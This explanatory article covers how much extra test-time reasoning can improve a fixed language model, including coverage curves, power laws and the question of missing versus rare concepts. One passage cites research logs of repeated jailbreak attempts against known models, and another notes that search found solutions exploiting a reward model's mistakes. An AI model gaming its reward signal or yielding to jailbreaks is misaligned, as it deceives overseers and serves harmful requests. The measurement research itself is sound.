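# What limits how much extra test-time reasoning can improve a fixed model

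## What stays fixed when a model thinks longer, and what grows?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Pre-training adjusts them on a very large body of text until the program predicts human writing well, which yields a base model. Developers then usually train the base model further, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and the result is a fixed model. It can still do better on a hard problem if it gets more time to write out steps, make further attempts or search through possible plans. Researchers call this extra computation test-time reasoning, or test-time scaling, and they disagree about how much it can improve a model. Some think the ideas a model acquired in training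 set the limit and more thinking only exploits them. Others think enough well-organised search, with notes kept along the way, can let a fixed model go beyond those ideas.

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one, it runs a forward pass, in which the network's layers process the text so far and compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. The text the model takes into account is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of about 11%.

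A chain of thought is a stretch of intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as turning one prediction, from question x to answer y, into a generation of many steps, with the answer at the end. If z stands for a possible chain, the chance p that one attempt succeeds is a weighted average over all the chains the model might write:

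p = Σ P(z | x) · P(correct answer | x, z)

The weights fix both factors for every possible text, so writing a longer chain changes only the text they apply to. A useful partial result in z can make a correct answer likely when it was very unlikely from the question alone, and a mistake in z can do the opposite. Models trained to reason at length often go back and revise, so for them *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes too far when it says that a single chain with an early error has no mechanism for recovery. Early errors are still a real danger for these models.

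When a model thinks longer, its weights stay fixed, and so does the number of layers in each forward pass. The text in the context grows, up to the limit of the window, and the number of separate attempts can grow too. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate test-time learning, which changes the state of the model, from test-time scaling, which spends more computation and typically leaves no lasting change. They count prompts and external memory as part of the state, and they say the boundary is not strict. A file of notes that a model writes for itself could count as either. Here it counts as test-time reasoning as long as the weights do not change, although some writers doubt that notes can ever substitute for changing the weights.

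### One long chain or many attempts

A model can use extra test-time computation serially or in parallel. In serial (or sequential) reasoning, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines it, later computations depend on earlier ones. In parallel reasoning, the computations run independently, for instance when a model answers the same question 64 times and the most common answer is chosen. "Budget forcing" is a crude way to lengthen a serial chain. The software blocks the marker that would end the model's thinking and inserts the word "Wait", and the model continues.

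Parallel attempts all start from the same question, so each has the same chance of success, p. A serial attempt starts with the earlier work in context, so its chance of success can rise or fall as the run proceeds. The serial method is attractive because of the possible rise. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) lists what a longer chain might do: build on past thoughts, try other approaches and check its own reasoning at different stages. Many systems combine the two methods. Recursive self-aggregation, for example, keeps a pool of answers and writes each new answer after reading a few old ones chosen at random.

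In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested whether serial reasoning builds on itself in practice. They describe any serial method by three functions, which write the first answers, turn the current answers into the next ones, and pick what to return. They ran three methods with three models on three sets of mathematics and game problems, and looked for attractors, which are sets of answers that a run is unlikely to leave once it enters them. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds, though this ranged from 23.3% to 88.7% across combinations of method, model and problem set.

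A run can get stuck on a wrong answer even when the model could reach a right one. Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs of the same method and model on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs where both runs ended in attractors, one run settled on only wrong answers and the other did not. The researchers then tried switching between different models during a run, reasoning that one model's attractor might not trap another. These mixed runs found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than parallel sampling did, but they used more than one set of weights. For a single off-the-shelf model with no outside feedback, the researchers found little evidence in earlier work that serial methods solve problems that parallel sampling cannot.

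### Seven cards in a circle

A small puzzle from *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the remaining terms. Seven cards lie in a circle. The task is to number them so that, for four cards in a row, the card's two neighbours have the same number as each other, and for the other three cards, the neighbours' numbers differ. One solution is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

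A blind guesser fills the seven places at random with 0, 1 or 2. Of the 2,187 possible sequences, 42 work, so the probability p that one guess succeeds is about 1.9%. The chance that at least one of k guesses is right is called pass@k. For independent attempts at one problem, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 18% for ten guesses and 86% for a hundred.

A correct guess is useful only if a verifier can identify it. A verifier is anything that scores or checks a candidate. Here it is the rules of the puzzle, which take seconds to apply. Elsewhere it may be a proof checker, software tests, a second model trained to score candidates, or the model itself. The selection rule picks one candidate from those generated. "Return the guess that passes the check" works well for the cards, but a majority vote would fail because the correct guesses are spread over 42 different sequences, none of them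 more common than a wrong one. The stopping rule determines whether to continue or answer now, for example "stop at the first guess that passes, or after a hundred". A bad stopping rule can waste a great deal of computation on one problem, which *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) and much of the field call overthinking.

Coverage is the share of problems in a set that at least one attempt solves. Suppose the set also includes a second puzzle, with 21 cards of which 18 in a row have matching neighbours. Only 126 of its about 10.5 billion sequences work. After a hundred guesses at each puzzle, the guesser has most likely solved the small one but not the large one, which gives a coverage of one half. It would need about 58 million guesses to have an even chance of solving the large one.

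A solver can fail here in two ways. The first guesser can use every number the large puzzle needs, but it fails because the right combination is so rare. Suppose a second guesser uses only 0 and 1. Every solution needs three different numbers, so its p is exactly zero, and no amount of guessing helps.

An idea from school algebra removes the difficulty. If the seven cards are labelled a to g, each "same neighbours" condition becomes an equation: b = g, a = c, b = d, c = e. Substituting leaves a-b-a-b-a-f-b, and the other three conditions require a, b and f to differ. The large puzzle takes eighteen equations instead of four, which is a little tedious but not difficult. So on seven cards, search makes up for the missing idea with modest extra work, but on twenty-one it doesn't. A language model's case is less clear than the guesser's, because the network gives nearly every token at least a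 small probability. Its p is hardly ever exactly zero, and a missing idea may look just like a rare one.

The essay also records how several models did on the seven-card puzzle, but this evidence is anecdotal because each model had only one or two runs. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its steps but was still mostly wrong. DeepSeek's R1, which was trained for reasoning, solved the puzzle. Another DeepSeek model failed at selection, because it found the key idea several times in a very long transcript but did not keep it and submitted a wrong answer.

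### Four meanings of "concept"

Writers who argue about whether a model "has" a concept may mean any of four things. The simplest is a fact, such as the name of a book's author. The second is a skill, meaning the model can correctly apply an idea, such as the inverse of a function, to many new problems. The third is an internal representation, a pattern in the network's intermediate values from which an outside observer can identify the idea. The fourth is a solution strategy with usable probability, meaning the model uses it on the problem at hand often enough for it to appear within a practical number of attempts.

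A model can encode a plain fact and still fail to produce it in a large number of samples. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open models, such as the name of a person's spouse or a singer's record label, and drew 1,000 answers per question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge whether an answer was correct from the network's internal values. In 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list by hand. In 9% of the questions, the classifier scored it above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

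The experiment shows that a failed search, even a long one, is poor evidence that a model lacks relevant knowledge. But it covered only short factual answers, given without long reasoning, from models with seven to nine billion weights, and the classifier learned from labelled examples. It doesn't show that models also have hidden strategies for proofs.

From here on, "concept" on its own means a skill, a reusable idea that the model can apply correctly across many problems. A model's concept repertoire is the set of such ideas it can use without being taught them in its context. A model may have a concept and still fail to try it without a prompt. For example, it might do every exercise correctly when told to use inverse functions, but never try them in a thousand attempts at a problem that doesn't mention them.

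Disputes often confuse these senses. Lee (2024), in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience*, argues that models learn concepts in training and seem unable to learn new ones while they work. His main example is Steve Newman, a former olympiad contestant, solving a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Newman worked through examples, spotted a pattern, found that it failed, noticed more general ones and dropped several ideas along the way. Lee grants that the general strategies Newman used ("play with examples, look for patterns") should be easy to train into a model, but he thinks models lack the feel for the particular problem that Newman developed as he worked. That feel is closer to knowing which strategy to try next than to acquiring a new reusable idea, and evidence about one need not apply to the other.

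### Intuition and search, generator and assessor

In a discussion that predates today's reasoning models, azsantosk, who posted *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* on LessWrong in May 2023, divided the quality of reasoning into intuition, meaning how good the first guess is, and search, meaning how much more thinking improves on it. A commenter thought failure at the olympiad would suggest that models needed to be bigger. azsantosk thought it would suggest that they needed better search, because models could already learn good intuitions from enough good data, while the systems of the day wrote out an attempt, checked it and, if it failed, discarded the partial work and started again. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but their systems had both better training and longer reasoning, so we can't tell from their success which of the two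 had been limiting the models.

The essay with the card puzzle makes a different distinction, between thought generation, which produces ideas, and thought assessment, which weighs them deliberately. It argues that language models have a generator but no specialised assessor. It credits the central insight to Sarah Constantin, who compared GPT-2, an early model, to a person who isn't concentrating. The essay concedes that a generator can in principle do any step-by-step reasoning if its output is fed back in as input. This becomes difficult when the steps are hard to check, and most difficult when the step needed is a new concept. A proof about abelian groups shows why concepts matter so much. A model can write it in two sentences only because the named theorems it cites already contain nearly all the work.

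Search includes producing the candidates, while an assessor is closer to a verifier and a selection rule inside the model's own thinking. A system can search widely and still judge badly, as the failed DeepSeek run did. The evidence for a separate assessor is thin, and *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* describes its own account of one as vague and its foundation as shaky. In the replies, several readers doubted that the brain has much special machinery for assessment. One suggested that training could compare many runs and reward the ways of breaking up a problem that reliably lead to correct answers, which would make good judgement another skill stored in the weights.

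## How much does more search buy?

The formula for the card guesser's odds applies to a single problem. Researchers usually want to know how a model does on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The benefit of extra attempts follows a different curve on a benchmark, because some problems are much harder for the model than others.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is small, this is close to e^(−kp), so the chance of failure halves about every 0.7/p attempts. If p is 0.001, it halves about every 693 attempts. At first, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, from 1% with ten attempts to 9.5% with a hundred. Returns only start to shrink noticeably as k gets close to 1/p.

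Suppose a benchmark has three equal groups of problems. The model's success probability is 0.1 in the first group, 0.001 in the second and exactly zero in the third.

| Attempts per problem | Solved where p = 0.1 | Solved where p = 0.001 | Solved where p = 0 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% |
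| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0% | 67% |

Coverage never passes 67%, because no number of attempts helps with the last group. It also nearly stalls well below that limit, rising only from 35% to 37% between 50 and 100 attempts. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts would miss almost the whole middle group.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as attempts increase, coverage approaches 100% minus the share of problems with p = 0, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In practice, a p of one in a trillion has the same effect as zero.

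The benchmark's average p is a bad guide to coverage after repeated attempts. In the example, the average is 3.4%, and the one-problem formula then predicts 97% coverage after 100 attempts, when the true figure is 37%. Bay and Yearick show that using the average always overestimates coverage if p varies between problems. Once the model has solved an easy problem, further attempts at it add nothing to coverage, so they can't make up for the hard problems it hasn't solved.

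### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows on five real benchmarks. They gave models 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), MiniF2F-MATH (problems whose solutions the program Lean can check as formal proofs) and CodeContests (competitive programming). They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where the model has to fix reported faults in real software, because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files.

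On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Some weaker models gained proportionally much more. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The Pythia result is weak evidence of mathematical ability, because only the final answer was checked and a bad solution can end in the right number. On CodeContests, where a program has to pass tests, all eight Pythia models solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues guessed that the models had seen too little code in training.

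Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers gave two sizes of Llama 3 the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-weight model covered more problems than the 70-billion-weight model on three benchmarks, but the larger model almost always covered more on CodeContests.

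The word problems had no tests or proof checker to identify correct attempts, so Brown and colleagues had to use a majority vote or a reward model, a network trained to score answers, and most of the benefit disappeared. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest accuracy gain from any selection rule was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but the selection rules failed to select it for more than half of them.

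These models and their scores are now well out of date, but researchers have stayed interested in the shape of the curves for longer. Over much of its range, coverage rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. The fit was good in most cases but visibly poor in some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs.

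### Where the power law comes from

That formula is a power law in which the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks in proportion to a power of k. When coverage is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially with k, which is far faster than any power law, yet the average over problems falls slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to how success probabilities are spread across a benchmark.

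Let f(p) describe that spread, so that f is large at values of p that many problems share. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) f(p) dp.

When k is large, e^(−kp) is practically zero unless p is about 1/k or smaller. Only the hardest problems still count, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

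F(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

The integral over u, written Γ(b), doesn't depend on k, so the result is a power law with exponent b. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives this proof. Roughly, the power law arises because after k attempts the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. Most of the backlog is therefore problems with p below 1/k, and their share of all problems is (C/b)·k^(−b).

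For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, the same average, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved.

A smaller b means more problems have success rates near zero, so reducing the failure rate takes many more attempts. Bay and Yearick point out that halving an exponential failure rate takes a fixed number of extra attempts, while halving a power-law one requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/b). That factor is 2 for b = 1, 4 for b = 0.5, and 16 for b = 0.25.

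The equal gain for each tenfold increase in attempts has a similar cause. Suppose equal numbers of problems have p between 0.1 and 0.01, between 0.01 and 0.001, and so on. With ten times as many attempts, the model then solves the problems in roughly one more range, so coverage rises linearly with the logarithm of k. The three-group example is a crude version of this, with wide gaps between the steps.

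Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, f must have this kind of tail near zero. They checked the account against logs of Pythia models attempting 128 problems from MATH, and logs of repeated attempts to "jailbreak" well-known models (get them to comply with requests they should refuse) using 159 harmful prompts. On individual problems and prompts, the failure rate fell exponentially as expected, and in most cases the average still followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data, where its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded against it within the allotted attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the average's decline.

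The derivation assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that no attempt influences another. Sampling afresh each time almost guarantees this, but a serial method would violate it. Bay and Yearick checked these assumptions on a log in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, in five separate sessions. Success rates on individual problems varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise.

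The tail is less well supported, because when 1,000 attempts have all failed, the data show only that p is probably below a few in a thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues fill in this region by fitting a smooth curve. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual method's error. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also forecasts success at large numbers of attempts from a limited sampling budget, but the sampled data alone can't confirm such a forecast.

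*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that the success counts from n attempts at each problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, however many problems the benchmark has. Coverage beyond n attempts also depends on higher moments.

The simplest case is one attempt per problem (n = 1). Suppose every problem on one benchmark has a probability p = 0.1 of being solved on each attempt, while on a second benchmark a tenth of the problems have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. A single attempt at each problem solves about 10% on both. After 100 attempts, coverage is almost 100% on the first and still 10% on the second. Larger samples rule out such extreme pairs, but a forecast past the sampled range always depends partly on the curve the forecaster chose.

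### Which problems benefit

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how the gains depend on difficulty, using 500 questions from MATH and a Google model, PaLM 2-S*. They measured difficulty for this model by sampling 2,048 answers to each question and sorting the questions by success rate into five equal bins. They chose MATH because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and must draw difficult inferences from it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about problems that need an idea the model lacks.

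One set of experiments used a reward model that scores every step of a solution. The simplest method sampled complete solutions and chose among them by score. Beam search scored partial solutions and extended only the most promising. Beam search did much better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. On the two easiest bins, more beam search made results worse because it found solutions that exploited mistakes in the reward model, including some padded with repetitive steps. On the third and fourth bins, beam search gave consistent improvements. On the hardest bin, no method made much progress.

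In the other set of experiments, the researchers trained the model further so that it could revise its own answers. Simply asking a model to correct itself did little good at the time. Long chains of revisions slightly outperformed the same number of independent attempts, but about 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so a selection rule had to consider every answer in the chain. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while several independent chains, each with some revisions, worked best on harder ones.

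Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty roughly matched the accuracy of sampling complete solutions while using as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 samples instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples used to measure the difficulty.

Snell and colleagues also compared the smaller model, with extra test-time computation, against a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They gave both the same total compute for training and use. The smaller model needs less compute to train and to generate each token, so it can use the difference to work longer on each question. The fewer questions developers expect to ask, the more of the saved training compute is available for each one. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions, but on the hardest ones, more pre-training was the better use of the compute.

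*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extends the favourable part of this result much further. It reports that, with a carefully tuned search, a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a model with seven billion beat the reasoning models DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. The best search method again depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. The small models relied on a separately trained reward model for much of the judging. MATH-500 is a set of school competition problems, many of which a small model can solve occasionally, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model could catch up on problems where its p is close to zero.

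### Training against searching

Researchers had measured the tradeoff between training and search before language models could reason at any length. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The players were neural networks trained by self-play with AlphaZero, and each network guided a tree search over possible continuations at every move. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training.

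Jones tested selected snapshots from the 9×9 board, each a fixed model in the sense used here, and varied the number of positions they searched per move from 1 to 512. As search grew, each snapshot's strength followed an S-curve, rising steeply in the middle and flattening at the top. A snapshot with ten times the training compute could match another's strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position.

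Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that they substituted for each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. The exchange rate also leaves out how often anyone uses the model. Suppose that training takes as much compute as a million searches. Training ten times longer then takes an extra nine million searches' worth of compute and cuts the compute needed for each later search by 14/15, so it reduces total compute only after about 9.6 million searches. For a handful of very hard problems, searching takes far less compute than training longer.

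In Hex, a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Repeated sampling gives the same odds in a simple game where two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that a network might in effect hold a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but says the match could be a coincidence.

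In early 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen argued more broadly from Jones's S-curves that search improves performance at once, but the gains soon level off, and after that only a better model can make the search better. If more search were enough, computers would have mastered chess in the 1960s, because it was never hard to examine more positions than a grandmaster does, only to examine the right ones. In his view, long reasoning is mainly valuable for the training data it produces. When a model finally finds an answer, its developers can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. A fixed model can't benefit from that training, so on this view it stays on the flat part of its curve.

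In the Hex results, the gains from search level off, but the results only go up to 512 positions per move. A strong snapshot may also level off because it already plays almost perfectly. The limit comes from how much compute is available. Hex is finite and its rules determine who has won, so an exhaustive search with enough compute would play perfectly with any network, however bad. Gwern's argument is about search that is feasible to run, and it carries over to language models if bad candidates multiply as quickly as bad moves do and the model can't avoid them without a lot of compute.

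Brown and colleagues compared the coverage curves of models from the same family and found similar slopes, with the curves of better models shifted to the left. If that is right, switching to a better model has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. In the derivation, this happens when training multiplies every small p by the same factor.

A later study of coding benchmarks, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), points to something stronger. It relates the pass rate Q to training compute C and the number of attempts k by

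log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k.

The last term makes the value of extra attempts depend on training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the curves were steeper for models trained with more compute, so those models gained more from each doubling of attempts. Training would have this effect if it thins the tail of nearly hopeless problems and so raises b. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies that effect in a linear model that can be solved mathematically. The evidence from language models is still narrow, but if the pattern holds more widely, search is a poor substitute for training in models trained with less compute.

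Developers can also plan for search before they train a model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of a given training budget is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The rule doesn't account for how people will use the model afterwards. Roberts, Cho and colleagues added the number of attempts to the calculation in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and k attempts take about 2Nk operations per token. With both budgets fixed, a smaller model can train on more text and make more attempts. The researchers fitted two different formulas to 106 small models, and under both, the best model was much smaller than Chinchilla's and trained on far more text.

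They then tested the forecast by training small models heavily. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best heavily trained model (37 million weights) solved 49.9%, while the best model chosen by the Chinchilla rule (455 million weights) solved 27.3%. Their budget formula gives the small model about 27 attempts per question and the larger one about two. The small models did better on all eight tasks, and they kept an advantage after further training on three of them.

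This is not evidence that search can replace training, because both models used the same amount of training compute. The small one had fewer weights but was trained on more text. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple and didn't require long reasoning. The scores also measure coverage, so they assume that something can recognise the right answer without extra compute. Gwern had already objected to earlier claims that small, heavily trained models are the best use of compute, pointing out that such comparisons leave out the option of training a large model and then compressing it into a small one.

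### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Companies often chart the benefits of longer reasoning with accuracy on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. OpenAI introduced o1 this way in 2024, without numbers on the compute axis. The points lie near a straight line. Each step to the right multiplies the compute, so equal gains in accuracy need exponentially growing amounts of it. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that readers should therefore find such a line disappointing, even though it looks like steady progress.

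Ord calls exponential growth in compute the signature of brute force, and he notes that the curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which do come from brute force, look much the same between about 20% and 80%. He guesses that o1 does better than repeated sampling, but a straight line can't show this. He has similar doubts about the jump from o1 to its successor o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1, and cost about $3,000 for a task that a person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark and never showed the two models at the same cost.

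Moving the curve to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which Ord considers only modest progress. He would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that can't affect its decision. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but the exponent is half as large.

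Ord's reading is right about how much compute it takes to gain another percentage point on a benchmark, but the returns to thinking longer about one particular problem need not be logarithmic. If each attempt at a problem has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance of solving it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts for the first few hundred. The straight line on the chart comes from mixing problems of very different difficulty, so it doesn't show how much more search would help someone working on one theorem or one software fault.

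More search has a different effect when answers, such as plans or designs, can be better or worse instead of just right or wrong. Suppose a model's proposals vary in quality along a bell curve and a perfect judge picks the best. On average, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The quality of the best proposal therefore grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of proposals. For any distribution with thin enough tails, the expected best of n proposals grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n.

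Returns can be much better if very good proposals are less rare than a bell curve implies. If the share of proposals better than x falls as 1/x², the quality of the best of n proposals grows roughly as the square root of n, so a hundred times as many attempts give a result about ten times as good. Getting this gain requires a judge that can recognise an exceptional proposal among thousands of ordinary ones, and none of the experiments above measured whether language models' proposals are distributed this way.

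Checking partial work can also improve on logarithmic returns. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. Complete attempts succeed once in ten billion. If something can check each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in total, and the number of tries now grows in proportion to the length of the solution. Snell and colleagues tried to get this saving by using beam search with a learned checker, but the checker's mistakes removed much of the benefit at larger compute budgets. The saving also depends on the model having a reasonable chance of getting every step right. If one of the ten steps has a probability of one in a billion, the search will spend nearly all its time on that step.

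## How can a missing concept be told from a rare one?

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so any finite text the sampling rules permit has some chance of appearing. Unless the software discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, as some does, this includes a proof built on a concept the model never met in training. A program that picked among 100,000 tokens at random would also eventually write any given 50-token proof, but it would take about 10^250 attempts. So a solution is outside a model's reach when finding it takes too much computation, and a missing concept can differ from a rare one only in how much computation is needed.

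### Reach as a cost

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Very small values of p are easier to express in bits, as log₂(1/p). Each extra bit halves the chance of success and doubles the expected number of attempts. The unit comes from data compression, where the most efficient code gives likely texts shorter labels, with about log₂(1/q) bits for a text of probability q. So log₂(1/p) can be read as the length of the solution in a code based on the model's probabilities. Wording choices that don't affect correctness add nothing to this length, because p is the total probability of all correct versions.

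The blind guesser needs 5.7 bits for the seven-card puzzle and 26.3 bits for the 21-card puzzle. The guesser who never uses a third number needs infinitely many.

Suppose a solution requires ten decisions, and the model gets each one right one time in sixteen. Each decision adds 4 bits, so the solution is 40 bits long and takes about 10^12 attempts. Now suppose the model has a concept that leaves only two decisions, each of which it gets right one time in four. It uses the concept in one attempt in 256, which adds 8 bits, and the two decisions add 4 more. The solution is now 12 bits long and takes about 4,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the search takes about four seconds instead of 35 years.

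A model that lacks the concept may still be able to build it from ideas it has. If that takes 20 bits instead of 8, the solution is 24 bits long, and about 17 million attempts should find it. If it takes 60 bits, building the concept doesn't help, and the model is back at 40 bits. A concept is rare if a realistic number of attempts will produce it, and missing if it takes too many bits for that. The boundary shifts slowly as the number of attempts grows. A thousand attempts reach about 10 bits, a million reach about 20, and each further doubling adds one.

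At the extreme, a solver can do without learned concepts altogether. Levin search, which dates from 1973, inverts a function, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes it: given an output, it looks for an input that produces it. Here the function is a check on proposed answers, and the output wanted is "correct". The search runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits roughly a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time. If the best program for the problem is ℓ(A) bits long and needs time T_A, the search finishes within

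T ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build a theory of learning on this bound. They note that someone who has studied no mathematics could still prove a theorem by trying all possible proofs until one passes the check. Training speeds up this search, and they show that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals I(h:D), roughly the number of bits by which the training data D shorten the description of the solution h. In the example above, the concept saves 28 bits, which is a speed-up of about 270 million times. The theory requires a reliable checker, which Achille and Soatto admit makes it narrow.

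### What repeated failure can prove

Researchers can't usually calculate p, so they estimate it from attempts. If p is 3/n on every attempt, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is about e^(−3), or 5%. So after n attempts without a success, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. A thousand failures put p below about 0.3%, which makes −log₂ p at least 8.4 bits, and ten thousand put it below about 0.03%, or at least 11.7 bits.

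Failed attempts support only weak conclusions. The 12-bit solution in the example has a 78% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts and a 9% chance of not appearing in 10,000. To rule out a 40-bit solution, a researcher would need more than three trillion failures. Wu and colleagues made up to 16,384 attempts per question. If all of them fail, any solution is at least 12.4 bits, so there could be a 13-bit solution, a 40-bit solution or none. They therefore treat a question as accessible only if its success probability is above a chosen threshold, and leave aside whether the probability is zero.

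The 95% confidence level applies to a single problem. If a benchmark has a thousand problems, each with a success rate p of 3/n, the model will fail all n attempts on about fifty of them. The bound also applies only to one prompt and one set of sampling rules. A different prompt can change p enormously, so a hint is often a better test than another thousand failures. If adding "use inverse functions" raises a model's success rate from almost zero to one in sixteen, most of the difficulty was in thinking of the idea. If the rate stays near zero even with the hint and a definition, the model may lack the skill, although it could also have the skill and rarely produce some other step it needs.

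### Answers that the weights do not contain

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves a firmer limit for questions about "arbitrary facts", such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. For a question c, the correct answer A is equally likely to be any of m candidates, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. The model may reason at any length, answer repeatedly and take a vote, but it can't consult an outside source.

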